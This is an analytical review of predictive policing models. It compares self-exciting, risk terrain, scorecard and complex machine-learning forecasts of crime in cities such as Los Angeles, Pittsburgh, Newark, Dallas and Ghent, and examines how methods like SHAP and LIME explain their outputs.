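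θ and ω are also the same for all boxes. The statement that a recent burglary accounts for 37% of a cell's rate therefore relies on an average over many places, and nobody has measured how burglaries spread in that particular cell. Because the background comes only from the box's own past crimes, it can tell an officer that a place has a steady problem but not what the problem is. Mohler and colleagues describe lasting features and contagion as "only implicit mechanisms" in their model.

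The trials suggest that the background mostly determined which boxes the model chose. In the Southwest division, 97% of the model's boxes were on the list again the next day, and 62% were still there after 30 days, compared with only 3% of the human analyst's boxes. New burglaries can keep a box on the list, but a list this stable looks mostly like a list of chronic hot spots. For many boxes, it would have been wrong to tell officers that there had been a burst of burglaries.

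Patrolling the boxes may have reduced crime. Mohler and colleagues estimate that 1,000 minutes of patrol in the model's boxes prevented about one crime, a 7.4% reduction at average patrol levels. They found no statistically significant effect for the analysts' boxes, but the difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance. The estimates were 0.98 fewer crimes per 1,000 minutes for the model (standard error 0.43) and 0.47 fewer for the analysts (standard error 0.51), and the difference is smaller than its own standard error of about 0.67. Two of the researchers, Mohler and Brantingham, had also co-founded PredPol. Officers saw only boxes on a map, so the trials did not test whether they would have patrolled better if they had known how much of a box's score came from recent crime.

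### When a lasting feature looks like contagion

The split between background and recent crime may be wrong. For example, burglars might use an unlit alley behind a row of houses all year, committing another burglary every few weeks. If the model has data on the alley, it can assign these burglaries to a high background rate. If it doesn't, and its background rate can't reflect the alley in some other way, it can fit the same pattern only by treating each burglary as a cause of the next.

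Reinhart and Greenhouse measured this error with simulated crimes, for which they knew the right answer. Their model replaces the steady rate with one calculated from features of each place:

rate = exp(β₀ + β₁ × feature 1 + β₂ × feature 2 + …) + the effects of recent crimes

The software estimates the β values, which are weights, from the data. Reinhart and Greenhouse ran 100 simulations in which they generated crimes from two unrelated features plus a contagion effect, then fitted the model with and without the second feature. Leaving the feature out raised the estimate of θ by 0.18 on average and made the effect of each crime seem to last 70% longer than it really did.

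These average errors could change the explanation of the example cell. θ would rise from 0.2 to 0.38, and the average delay before a follow-on crime from 10 days to 17. The background would have to fall from 0.02 to 0.0155 to keep the long-run number of burglaries the same.

| | Correct model | Model with a feature missing |
|---|---|---|
| Expected burglaries per day | 0.044 | 0.048 |
| Share from background | 46% | 32% |
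| Share from the two recent burglaries | 54% | 68% |

The forecast changes by less than a tenth, and the cell might well keep its place on the patrol list. But the briefing would show recent burglaries as the source of two-thirds of the risk, and a commander might send officers to look for a burglar when the lasting problem is the alley. Checking the forecast against later crimes would probably not reveal the mistake, because the two forecasts are similar.

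Data from Pittsburgh suggest that this is a practical problem. Reinhart and Greenhouse fitted several versions of their model to the same 2,892 burglaries from one year. With population density as the only feature, θ was 0.76, so the model attributed about three-quarters of burglaries to earlier ones. θ fell to 0.59 when they added whether anyone lived on the block, the share of residents who were young men, the share who were Black, and the share of homes that were owner-occupied. It fell to 0.45 when they also let thefts and vehicle thefts raise the expected burglary rate.

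Even these figures may be too high. The models' errors over time resembled those in the simulations with a missing feature, and Reinhart and Greenhouse conclude that the models probably still left out other lasting differences between places. The margins of error around θ can't be relied on to include the true value either. In Reinhart and Greenhouse's simulations, the method used for Pittsburgh produced 95% intervals that contained the true θ only 63% of the time.

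There is still evidence for contagion between burglaries. Reinhart and Greenhouse cite two earlier studies in which simulations that included it matched real burglary patterns much better than simulations without it. But the size of the effect is in doubt, and a percentage in a briefing is a claim about how large it is.

PredPol's version is partly protected from this error because each box has its own background rate. A box beside the alley would have many burglaries over the year, and the model could assign them to the background without any data on alleys. Reinhart and Greenhouse accept that a background that captured all the differences between places would avoid the bias. But one small box provides little data in a year for estimating its background rate. If a building stood empty for three months and attracted burglars during that time, a background rate that is constant all year would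 not capture the temporary increase, and the burglaries would look like contagion.

Adding features can create a different problem for explanation. In the Pittsburgh model, the weight on the share of Black residents was 0.75. Since exp(0.75) is about 2.1, a block where all residents were Black would get roughly twice the background rate of an otherwise identical block with no Black residents. Reinhart and Greenhouse think this weight probably reflects poverty, which was not in the model. A faithful explanation of a block's score would still have to include race as a reason.

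### Risk terrain modelling

Risk terrain modelling, or RTM, starts from places instead of past incidents. An analyst divides the city into a grid of cells and lists features that might attract crime, such as bars, bus stops, vacant lots and pawn shops. The software turns each feature into several yes-or-no variables. For bars, these might record whether a cell is within one block of a bar, within two blocks, or in an area with an unusually high density of bars.

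This produces far more questions than a readable model can use, so the software has to choose. It fits a regression to the number of crimes in each cell and adds a penalty for large weights, which pushes the weights of unhelpful questions to zero. To decide how severe the penalty should be, it checks how well the results predict cells left out of the fitting. A second round of selection drops further questions whose contribution is too small to justify a more complicated model. The survivors are the risk factors, and each gets a relative risk, the exponential of its weight. A cell's forecast is then

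expected crimes = baseline × the relative risk of each factor present

Suppose the baseline, for a cell with none of the risk factors, is 0.1 robberies a year. The relative risk is 2 for being within a block of a bar, 1.5 for being near a vacant lot, and 1.8 for being near a bus stop. A cell with all three factors has a combined relative risk of 2 × 1.5 × 1.8 = 5.4, so the expected number is 0.54 robberies a year. The analyst can say that this cell should have 5.4 times as many robberies as a cell with none of the factors, and that being near a bar doubles the figure.

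How many of those robberies to attribute to the bar is harder to determine, because the answer depends on the order in which the analyst adds the factors. Adding the bar to the baseline first raises the forecast by 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.2, while adding it last raises the forecast by 0.27, from 0.27 to 0.54. The self-exciting model doesn't have this ambiguity, because it adds its parts instead of multiplying them. Multiplying also assumes that a bar doubles the risk both on a quiet street and beside a busy station, even if the real effects differ.

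RTM's main attraction is that it identifies risk factors people might be able to change. A kernel density map can show police which corner to patrol, but a risk factor such as proximity to a vacant lot also suggests clearing or fencing the lot. Reinhart and Greenhouse summarize the argument of RTM's developers that police can use their resources more efficiently by directing interventions at specific risk factors. RTM can also identify a place as high-risk before much crime has happened there. Rutgers' *A Multi-Jurisdictional Test of Risk Terrain Modeling and a Place-Based Evaluation* describes a plan to allocate patrols to high-risk areas "regardless of the presence of prior crimes".

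That project covered Chicago, Colorado Springs, Glendale in Arizona, Kansas City and Newark, according to the data archive ICPSR. It was quasi-experimental, meaning the researchers did not assign places to the programme at random. *Micro Places*, from the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy, rates the Newark part as rigorous and effective. The investigators were Leslie Kennedy, Joel Caplan and Eric Piza. Kennedy and Caplan had developed RTM, so the project was not an independent test of it.

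Kansas City also ran a year-long programme of risk-based policing. In *Facilitators and Impediments to Designing, Implementing, and Evaluating Risk-Based Policing Strategies*, Caplan, Piza and Kennedy (2018) use this term for strategies built on RTM. Violent crime in the target areas fell by 22.6% relative to comparison areas, according to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programmes. CrimeSolutions rates the programme "Promising", which means it may produce the intended result.

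These results are encouraging for the programmes as a whole, but each programme combines a map, extra police attention and whatever else the city does in the target areas. The extra attention might have reduced crime just as much in places picked by counting past crimes.

RTM's forecasting record gives little reason to treat its factors as causes. In Dallas, the random forest greatly outperformed both RTM and kernel density. RTM also lagged in the Newark comparison by Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana, where kernel density was competitive. Even better accuracy would not have shown that the factors cause crime. Wheeler and Steenbeek also trained a random forest on only each cell's map coordinates, which, like the clinics in the invented city, do not cause robberies, and it still predicted robberies very well.

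A relative risk of 2 for bars means that cells near a bar have twice as many robberies as cells that are far from one but match on every other factor in the model. Wheeler and Steenbeek point out that such a comparison between cells shows the effect of a change within one cell, such as a bar closing, only under strict assumptions.

Contagion between crimes can distort the relative risks too. Reinhart and Greenhouse simulated crimes that set off others nearby, then fitted an ordinary regression on features of each cell. The weights of the real risk factors shrank towards zero, and they shrank more when the contagion was stronger. Some crimes near a risk factor had set off others in cells without it, which made the two kinds of cell look more alike. A prevention team using such a model could overlook a feature that matters.

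The software is also less open than its output. Public descriptions omit the value of one penalty in the selection step, so Wheeler and Steenbeek could not fully reproduce that step and tried two values of their own.

RTM's usual explanations, in terms of bars and vacant lots, may not cover everything in the model. Wheeler and Steenbeek fitted one version for Dallas with demographic data on residents and one without. They reported only the version with demographic data because it was much more accurate on every measure they used. A police force that chose that version for its accuracy could not faithfully explain the scores by bars and vacant lots alone.

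## Short scorecards and rules, and what they cost in accuracy

An analyst can follow every step of a risk terrain model and still be unable to keep the whole model in mind, so some researchers build deliberately short models, such as a scorecard with a few points to add up or a list of if-then rules. These should appeal to a police force that has to justify its patrols, as long as they don't miss much more crime than a complex model would.

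### Rudin's argument for simple models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should stop attaching explanations to complex models and use interpretable ones instead. Her argument comes down to five premises:

1. Mistakes in decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment can do severe harm, so people need to be able to check the models behind them.
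2. A separate explanation of a complex model must sometimes be wrong. If it matched the model in every case, nobody would need the original model.
3. An explanation can be correct and still leave out too much. A picture of where a neural network "looked" in a photograph does not show what it did with that part.
4. People find it hard to combine a black box with what they know themselves, and long lists of inputs invite errors.
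5. When the data are a table of meaningful quantities, simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones.

COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, shows the problem with long lists of inputs. It needs more than 130, and Rudin points out that if staff mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all questionnaires will contain an error. (If the errors are independent, the figure is 73%.) COMPAS also ignores how serious the current charge is. Judges have to account for that themselves, and many may not know they need to.

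Rudin's argument depends mostly on the premise that simple models can be as accurate as complex ones. Otherwise, a police force would have to choose between a model it can explain and one that predicts crime more accurately. Rudin's clearest example is a list of three rules that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On records from Broward County, Florida, the list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, as Rudin notes, so this comparison doesn't show that three rules can match the best machine learning models.

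Her work on New York City's electricity grid is better evidence. Her team's algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data. The team gained much more by understanding its models, because this exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

Rudin also gives a reason to expect accurate simple models in many fields. Limited data can rarely identify one best model, and very different kinds of models often do about equally well. She calls all the reasonably accurate models together the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. That is a good reason to look for one, but a reasonably accurate model may still be less accurate than the best one by enough to matter to a police force. A large set may also contain several simple models that are equally good but explain the same forecast differently.

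She concedes that interpretable models take more computing and more expert time, and that companies earn less from a model that any customer could copy. She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box where an interpretable model performs as well. As a milder alternative, she proposes requiring organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana's study of Newark, New Jersey, makes this kind of comparison for crime forecasting.

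### Three ways to build a readable model

The Newark study includes three methods that researchers designed to be interpretable. The first produces scorecards. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, including Rudin, 2022) describes software that derives a scorecard from data in a few minutes. The software first looks for a small set of inputs that predicts the outcome well, with every weight between −5 and 5. It tries each input alone, keeps the ten best models, tries adding each remaining input to those, and repeats this until it reaches the size limit. Next, it collects other sets of inputs that predict almost as well. Finally, it converts the weights to whole-number points.

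Plain rounding does that last job badly. Liu and colleagues give an example with weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Half the inputs vanish, and the first counts no more than the third. Multiplying the weights by 3 before rounding gives 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0, which keeps their proportions much better. FasterRisk tries many multipliers and rounds the weights one after another, so that each choice can make up for the errors of the earlier ones. The user adds up the points and reads the risk from a table, which comes from the formula

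risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(points + constant) / multiplier))

The software offers a choice of cards. In an example about breast lesions, two five-item cards ranked patients almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859 on test data, but only one of them gives a 50-year-old patient a point for age. Each card accurately shows how its own score is calculated, so if a patient asked whether her age mattered, the answer would depend on which card the clinic had picked.

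*SIRUS* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for making such reasons more stable. Removing 2 or 3% of the data can change the shape of an ordinary decision tree, so the reasons drawn from it may depend partly on which cases happened to be in the sample. SIRUS starts with a random forest but lets the trees split an input only at a few fixed points, typically those that divide the data into tenths. The same splits therefore appear in many trees. The software keeps the most frequent splits and short combinations of splits, and removes redundant ones. Each becomes a rule with two possible outputs, one for cases that meet its condition and one for cases that don't. The forecast is the unweighted average of the rules' outputs.

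Bénard and colleagues give an example that uses seven rules to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The first rule gives women a 74% chance of surviving and men 19%. The second gives passengers in first or second class 56% and those in third class 24%. A woman who travelled alone in third class on an £8 ticket gets 74%, 24%, 25%, 20%, 35%, 64% and 72% from the seven rules, an average of 45%. When they varied the data, an average of five or six rules stayed the same. The seven rules had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.87 for a random forest.

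An Explainable Boosting Machine is readable without being short. It gives every input its own curve and adds up their values:

log-odds of crime = constant + curve 1 (input 1) + curve 2 (input 2) + …

Boosting builds a model from many small corrections, each trained on the errors that remain. Here each correction usually involves a single input, so an analyst can plot what the model has learned about, say, last month's burglaries as a curve. The curve can bend, so that the tenth burglary adds less than the first. The model can also include terms for pairs of inputs. If the constant is −3 and the curves for past crime and population give 1.2 and 0.5, the total is −1.3, which corresponds to a risk of 21%. With two inputs, this is about as easy to follow as a scorecard, but with dozens, nobody can keep the sum in mind, even though each curve is still clear.

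### The Newark comparison

Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana divided Newark into cells 1,000 feet on a side. For each cell and each month from 2020 to 2023, their models estimated whether police would record at least one crime of a given type. The inputs were the cell's crime over the previous six months, smoothed crime in the surrounding cells, census figures, the presence of businesses and public places, and the weather. The researchers tested the models on a fifth of the data. Aggravated assaults and homicides, which they counted together, occurred in about 9% of cells in a given month.

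One of their four criteria for interpretable models was sparsity, and they set the limit at ten elements. To keep the inputs meaningful to practitioners, they left out lawyers' offices, which predicted some crimes well but which a local programme could not act on.

Five other models competed with FasterRisk, SIRUS and the boosting machine. Three were standard in crime analysis: a moving average of the cell's own crime over six months, a kernel density model and a risk terrain model. The fourth was a logistic regression with a penalty that left it at most ten inputs. The last was XGBoost, which combines 500 decision trees and which nobody could work through by hand. The results for assault and homicide were:

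| Model | AUC | Recall in top 10% of cells | Precision in top 10% of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable Boosting Machine | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| XGBoost | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Penalised regression | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| FasterRisk scorecard | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| SIRUS rules | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Kernel density | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Risk terrain model | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Moving average | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

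The scorecard's AUC was within 0.04 of the best model's. For the other four types of crime, the gap was between 0.01 and 0.03, although SIRUS was 0.07 behind for theft. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is limited, which supports Rudin's view.

An AUC measures how often a model ranks pairs of cells correctly, so the gap of 0.04 means that the scorecard ranks about 82 pairs in 100 correctly, instead of 86. They wrongly describe the gap as 4% more observations misclassified. They also stress that the scorecard detected 86% of the cells with an assault or homicide. That figure depends on a cut-off chosen to balance the two kinds of error, and their results imply that the scorecard flagged about 37% of all cells at that cut-off, which is more than any police force could cover with extra patrols.

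### The gap where patrols are decided

In the top 10% of cells, the boosting machine had a recall of 0.39 and the scorecard 0.31. A patrol list covering 10% of Newark would have about 82 cells, and about 75 cells in the city see an assault or homicide in an average month. The boosting machine's list would include 29 of those 75 and the scorecard's list 23. Switching from the boosting machine to the scorecard lowers the AUC by about a twentieth, but it reduces the number of these cells on the list by about a fifth. With 716 positive cases in the test data, chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

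Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana prefer the AUC partly because they want policymakers to learn from the models about crime across the whole city, and the highest-risk cells are often already well known. As they put it, anyone can predict that somebody will be robbed in Times Square tonight. Their reason applies better to research than to patrol planning.

Even 10% is far more than the Los Angeles trials used, where the boxes covered 1.3% of the Southwest division. The Newark paper has no table of results for a list that short, and the order of the models could change again. In Pittsburgh, a moving average, the weakest model in Newark, did best at the number of cells that police could feasibly patrol.

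The kernel density model did slightly better than the scorecard in the top 10%, though the difference could be due to chance. The model is a regression that combines a smoothed map of crime with the moving average and a separate constant for every census tract (a small census district), so it is more complex than its name suggests. Its published fit statistics imply about 90 coefficients, even though the paper classifies it as sparse. The weight on the smoothed map is slightly negative, so more crime nearby lowers a cell's score when the other terms are held constant. It would therefore be wrong to explain a high score by saying that there has been a lot of crime nearby. The paper also gives three different bandwidths for the map (2,000, 500 and 300 feet).

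All the results in the table may be too good, because the researchers probably did not reserve the later months for testing. The paper does not state how they split the data, but the row counts and crime shares suggest a random split. The training and test parts have 39,456 rows in total, which is exactly 822 cells times 48 months. (The text gives 555 cells, which doesn't fit.) The training part has 31,565 rows, which is not a whole number of months or cells, and the share of rows with each type of crime is nearly the same in both parts.

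If the researchers did split the data that way, a model could learn from a cell's March and May data and then "forecast" its April. Flexible models probably benefit most from this, since they can learn to recognise individual cells from census figures that stay the same all year. Some of the boosting machine's lead might therefore disappear in real use, but only a test on later months could show whether it would.

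### Reading the scorecard closely

The Newark scorecard for assault and homicide has eight items:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Born in US | 1 |
| Single householder | 1 |
| Automobile repair service | 1 |
| Smoothed past crime nearby | 1 |
| Past crime in neighbouring cells | 1 |
| Census tract 34013001900 | 2 |
| Cell number 42 | 5 |
| Cell number 766 | 5 |

A score of 0 means a 27.6% risk of an assault or homicide that month, 2 means 50%, 5 means 80.9%, and 17, the maximum, means 99.9%. Anyone could add up the points in a few seconds, so the scorecard appears to be what Rudin asks for. But Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana do not check it against the other tables in their paper, and some simple checks of this kind reveal serious problems.

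The card's stated risks are far too high. Even the lowest is three times the actual average of about 9%. The chosen cut-off was a risk of 42%, which takes in every cell with 2 points or more. The card gives all of these cells a risk of at least 50%, but only about 21% of them had an assault or homicide. In the top tenth of cells, the stated risk was at least 83%, but only 28% had an assault or homicide.

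The ranking of the cells can still be useful. The boosting machine has the same fault. One possible cause is that the software gave the cells with crime the same total weight in training as the cells without crime, which is common when crime is rare. This would multiply the predicted odds of crime by nearly ten. Undoing this would turn the card's 27.6% into about 4% and its 83% into about 33%, which is much closer to what happened. The paper doesn't mention this step, so this is only a guess.

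The scorecard's points are also inconsistent. A place could score between 13 and 17 only if it were in both cell 42 and cell 766, which is impossible. A cell outside the three named locations can score at most 5, for a risk of 80.9%, which is below the 83% cutoff for the top tenth. The named locations are two cells and one census tract, and a tract covers about nine cells on average, so they contain too few cells to fill a list of 82.

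The model must therefore have used something other than whole points, most likely continuous census and crime values, with one point for each standard deviation above the city's average. The card doesn't give the averages or standard deviations, so nobody could calculate those points from it. The SIRUS rules for Newark have a similar defect, since one of them depends on whether women's median age is below −0.0109. Liu and colleagues generally turn inputs into yes-or-no questions before building a card, which would have avoided the problem.

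Two of the items only identify a cell. If a resident of cell 766 asked why police kept coming, the accurate answer would be that the model adds five points because it is cell 766. These items may well improve the forecasts, because some places have had high crime for years. But they give no reason for the crime and no guidance on reducing it, so they fail the researchers' own test of meaningful inputs. If conditions in the cell improved, the five points would remain until someone refitted the model.

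Even the ordinary items may not measure what their names suggest. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana describe "Born in US" as a share of residents, but their appendix lists numbers of people, so a high value could simply mean that many people live in the cell. The appendix also pairs variable names with the wrong census codes, listing "median age" with the code for total population and "born in US" with the code for a count of employed people. These may be clerical errors in the table alone, since the same appendix labels all five of its pairs of charts "Vehicle theft". But if the software used these pairings, "median age" in the results means total population.

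The SIRUS rules make that possibility hard to dismiss. In the half of the data with the lower "median age", 0.4% of cells had an assault or homicide in a given month, compared with 18% in the other half. Age is unlikely to make a 47-fold difference, but a cell where hardly anyone lives would have few assaults. The way the researchers spread census figures over the cells could also explain the difference. They did it in proportion to area, which makes sense for a number of residents but not for a median age. A cell that covered a tenth of a census area would get a tenth of its median age. Either way, a commander who took the rules at face value would conclude that older neighbourhoods are more violent.

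The paper also misreads one of its own simple models, a penalised regression. It calls the share of US-born residents the most important factor, followed by single householders and the median age of women. These are the first three inputs in the table, with weights of 0.071, 0.068 and 0.062, but smoothed past crime, listed further down, has a weight of 0.314, more than four times the largest of them.

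These errors count against this scorecard more than against scorecards in general. An outsider can find them with a calculator because the whole model fits on half a page. If XGBoost had the same mislabelled inputs, they would be spread over 500 trees, and a reader would have little chance of noticing them. This supports Rudin's point that simple models are easier to correct. The errors also show that a short model needs checking before anyone uses it to explain a patrol decision.

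### Why Dallas seems to disagree

In Dallas, by contrast, complexity appeared to help. In Wheeler and Steenbeek's robbery study, *Mapping the Risk Terrain for Crime Using Machine Learning*, the random forest far outperformed the simpler models.

In *Recent Papers on Hot Spots of Crime in Dallas*, Wheeler (2020) attributes the poor performance of risk terrain modelling to its simplicity. A factor such as "within 800 feet of a subway entrance" raises the risk around every entrance in the city by the same proportion, although most entrances are fairly safe and a few are dangerous. The extra risk also stops abruptly at 800 feet, though real risk tends to fade with distance. A model with few factors also leaves many cells tied, because it can produce few different forecasts (only four with two yes-or-no factors, for example). A random forest can treat each entrance differently and let the risk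 fade gradually. The Newark scorecard could treat a particular place differently only by naming it.

Risk terrain models did poorly in both Dallas and Newark. The short models that did well in Newark used past crime and census figures, which the risk terrain model lacked. In Dallas, too, the random forest only slightly outperformed a count of earlier robberies, which is simpler than any scorecard. The type of information in a model seems to matter more than the model's length.

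Newark's moving average uses past crime but had an AUC of only 0.64 for assault, probably because six months of assaults in one cell is very little data. Most cells have no assaults in a typical month, so the average cannot distinguish many of the quiet cells from one another. For vehicle theft, which occurred in 23% of cells each month, the same method reached 0.84, slightly ahead of SIRUS. A plain count is better suited to long-term forecasts, such as those for Dallas.

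The Dallas data were also more detailed. The Dallas cells were 200 feet on a side, so 25 of them would fit into one Newark cell. The Dallas forest could use distances to bars or stations, while the Newark models used only whether a cell contained such a place. Coarse cells and yes-or-no inputs give a complex model less detail to use, so a police force with more detailed data might find a larger accuracy gap between simple and complex models than the one in Newark.

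The contrast is partly due to the choice of measure, since the Newark conclusion relies mainly on the AUC and the Dallas study used measures such as the PAI. The gap in Newark is also larger by the PAI than by the AUC. In the top 10% of cells, the boosting machine had a PAI of 3.92 and the scorecard 3.06.

Wheeler calls accurate prediction and simple interpretation "fundamentally conflicting goals", while Rudin says it is a myth that one must be traded for the other. Judging by these two cities, the conflict is real but often small, and its size depends on the inputs, the type of crime and the length of the patrol list. A police force could measure it by comparing how well a plain count, a scorecard and a complex model predict crime in later months of its own data, with each model choosing only as many cells as the force can patrol.

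Wheeler's solution was to keep the random forest and add an online map where users can click on a hot spot to see the factors that contributed to its score. In an illustration from the Dallas study, 3.6 of a cell's five predicted robberies come from the distance to the nearest liquor store, 1.3 from poverty and 0.1 from everything else. This breakdown is as short as a scorecard, but it is the kind of post-hoc explanation that SHAP produces and Rudin warns against.

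## Explaining a complex model after it has been trained

On Wheeler and Steenbeek's map of Dallas, most of the robberies predicted for one cell are attributed to the nearest liquor store. A second program calculated that figure from the output of the random forest, which does not itself contain it. Several methods can do this. They measure slightly different things about a cell, and they can produce different explanations for the same forecast.

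### How SHAP divides the credit

Suppose a model has two inputs, recent crime in a cell and the presence of bars. An invented cell has both, and the model gives it a 0.25 chance of a robbery this week. With neither input the forecast would be 0.05, with recent crime alone 0.15, and with bars alone 0.09. SHAP divides the rise of 0.20 between the two inputs by adding them in every possible order and averaging the results:

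| Order | Credit to recent crime | Credit to bars |
|---|---|---|
| Crime first, then bars | 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 | 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10 |
| Bars first, then crime | 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16 | 0.09 − 0.05 = 0.04 |
| Average | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The method comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. For a model with n inputs, the general formula is

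credit for input i = sum over sets S of the other inputs of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the forecast when the model has only the inputs in S, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, this share is always one half, as in the table. With 76 inputs, there are more than 10²² sets per input, so practical methods use shortcuts. TreeSHAP, the usual choice for models made of decision trees, uses the structure of the trees to shorten the calculation.

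SHAP would also settle how to divide a risk terrain model's forecast among its inputs. In the earlier example, a bar, a vacant lot and a bus stop raised a cell's forecast from 0.1 to 0.54 robberies a year, and the bar's share depended on when the analyst added it. Averaged over all six orders, the bar gets 0.18, the bus stop 0.15 and the vacant lot 0.11. These shares follow from SHAP's rule for dividing the increase and are not a finding about bars. In the two-input cell, crime and bars together add 0.06 more than the sum of their separate contributions, and SHAP assigns half of that extra to each because its rule treats inputs alike.

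Without bars, the forecast would fall by 0.10, from 0.25 to 0.15, so their credit of 0.07 does not measure the effect of removing them. Without the recent crime, it would fall by 0.16. The two falls add up to more than the whole rise because each includes the extra 0.06.

The credits also depend on what the cell is compared with. A model can't run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other cells. If all of those cells had bars, the starting forecast would be 0.09 instead of 0.05. Recent crime would then get a credit of 0.16 and bars would get nothing. Both explanations are correct, but one compares the cell with the whole city and the other with places that have bars.

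### LIME and counterfactuals

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) estimates how the forecast for a cell responds to small changes in that cell's data. The software makes many altered copies of the cell and runs the model on each one. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more influence to copies that resemble the real cell, and uses the formula's weights as the explanation.

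The invented cell has only four versions. If all four count equally, LIME gives the same credits as SHAP, 0.13 and 0.07. If each missing input divides a version's weight by four, the credits become 0.148 and 0.088. These add up to 0.236, although the forecast rose by only 0.20. LIME does not require the credits to add up to the rise in the forecast, and the analyst chooses how quickly the weights fall.

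*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) points out that a chart of LIME's results describes the simple formula, not how the full model reached its forecast. With dozens of inputs, LIME must also use a random sample of copies, so two runs on the same cell can give different reasons. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP steadier than LIME in a test on synthetic data. It also describes LIME as slower than TreeSHAP, whereas *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2023) calls LIME much faster, especially on tree-based models. A police force that wanted reasons for every cell every morning would have to time both methods on its own system.

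A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for a cell to stay off the list, which a resident might well ask. Suppose the list includes every cell with a forecast of at least 0.20. The invented cell's forecast would be 0.09 without the recent crime and 0.15 without the bars. Either change would keep it off the list, so someone who hears only one of these explanations could think it was the only reason. If the list instead includes the twenty cells with the highest forecasts, the explanation also depends on the forecast of the twenty-first.

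Like the other methods, a counterfactual describes only the model and does not predict what would happen if the bars closed.

### From the forecast to the cause

Researchers have used SHAP on crime forecasts mostly to learn which inputs matter. In 2022, Zhang and co-authors applied it to thefts in public places in Zigong, China. Their XGBoost model forecast two weeks at a time for 150-metre cells and beat both logistic regression and single decision trees. The model had 17 inputs, according to *Crime Prediction Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (2023). *Towards Public Administration Research Based on Interpretable Machine Learning* (Liu and Yu, 2026) lists the two with the largest contributions as the share of non-local residents and the share of people aged 25 to 44.

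SHAP calculates how much each input raises or lowers the forecast for each cell, so an analyst can map where each input raises it. A map of where non-local residents raise a theft forecast could easily be misread as a map of where outsiders cause theft. Non-local residents may live near stations and markets, where there are more people to steal from, and they may also be the victims. Kadar and Pletikosa (2018), in *Mining large-scale human mobility data for long-term crime prediction*, warn that the factors their model relied on are not necessarily those that best explain crime levels.

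The wording of such studies can encourage the mistake. Chen, Bowers and Cheng (2025), in *The impacts of specific place visitations on theft patterns*, used phone location data from nearly two million people in London to count weekday and weekend visits to nine types of place. Weekday visits to places to eat, drink or stay contributed most to forecasts of theft, as measured by SHAP values. The researchers call this an "impact", although their data show only that visits and thefts are correlated. The areas where these visits contributed most also changed over time, shifting to outer London in the first pandemic lockdown.

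Liu and Yu suggest a more careful use, in which researchers first find relationships that predict well and then test them with methods designed to identify causes. If an explanation attributed much of a model's prediction to bars, a police force would treat that as a reason to study the bars.

### The same burglaries, explained several ways

Most of these studies used SHAP alone, so they could not show whether another method would have given different reasons. *Comparing XAI techniques for interpreting short-term burglary predictions at micro-places* (Khalfa, Theinert and Hardyns, 2025) compared several explainable AI (XAI) methods on a single model. The model, again XGBoost, forecast whether each 200-metre cell in Ghent, Belgium, would have a burglary in a given week. It had 76 inputs on past burglaries, land use, residents, nearby places and weather. It was trained on data from 2014 to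 2017 and tested on data from 2018, across 1,859 cells that contained housing.

The forecasts were moderately good. The AUC was 0.78, and the top 5% of the area contained about 21% of the cells where burglaries occurred.

Khalfa and colleagues first ranked the inputs for the model as a whole, in three ways:

| Method | What it measures | Inputs at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | How much the model's error fell in training when trees split on the input | Ethnic diversity, street connectivity |
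| Permutation | How much the AUC falls when the input's values are shuffled among test cases | Land used for transport, residential land, street connectivity |
| Average SHAP | The average size of the input's credit, ignoring its sign | Street connectivity, land used for transport, residential land |

The lists overlap a good deal, and Khalfa and colleagues conclude that the permutation method, which needs less computation, could often replace SHAP for this purpose. But the differences matter to anyone who has to explain the model in public. A police chief using gain would have to name ethnic diversity first, while the other two methods rank it fourth, behind street layout and land use. Khalfa and colleagues advise caution with gain because it measures what happened in training and nobody can check it on separate data in the same way.

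They next compared SHAP with accumulated local effects as ways of plotting how the forecast changes with an input. Accumulated local effects changes the input in small steps and averages the resulting changes in the forecast. Both methods showed that the forecast rises as streets become better connected, then levels off.

The methods agreed less about combinations of inputs. In poorly connected areas, SHAP linked higher incomes to lower risk, but the other method showed a negative effect where incomes were low. Khalfa and colleagues report "strong convergent validity" for combinations as well as single inputs, which seems to overstate the agreement.

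For individual cells, they compared SHAP with LIME on four forecasts from one week: a correct warning, a false alarm, a correct all-clear and a missed burglary. For the correct warning and the false alarm, both methods attributed the high score partly to street connectivity and ethnic diversity. But SHAP's explanation also included burglaries over the previous few weeks, while LIME's included only the long-term trend. This difference could change what police do, since a recent burst and a lasting problem call for different responses.

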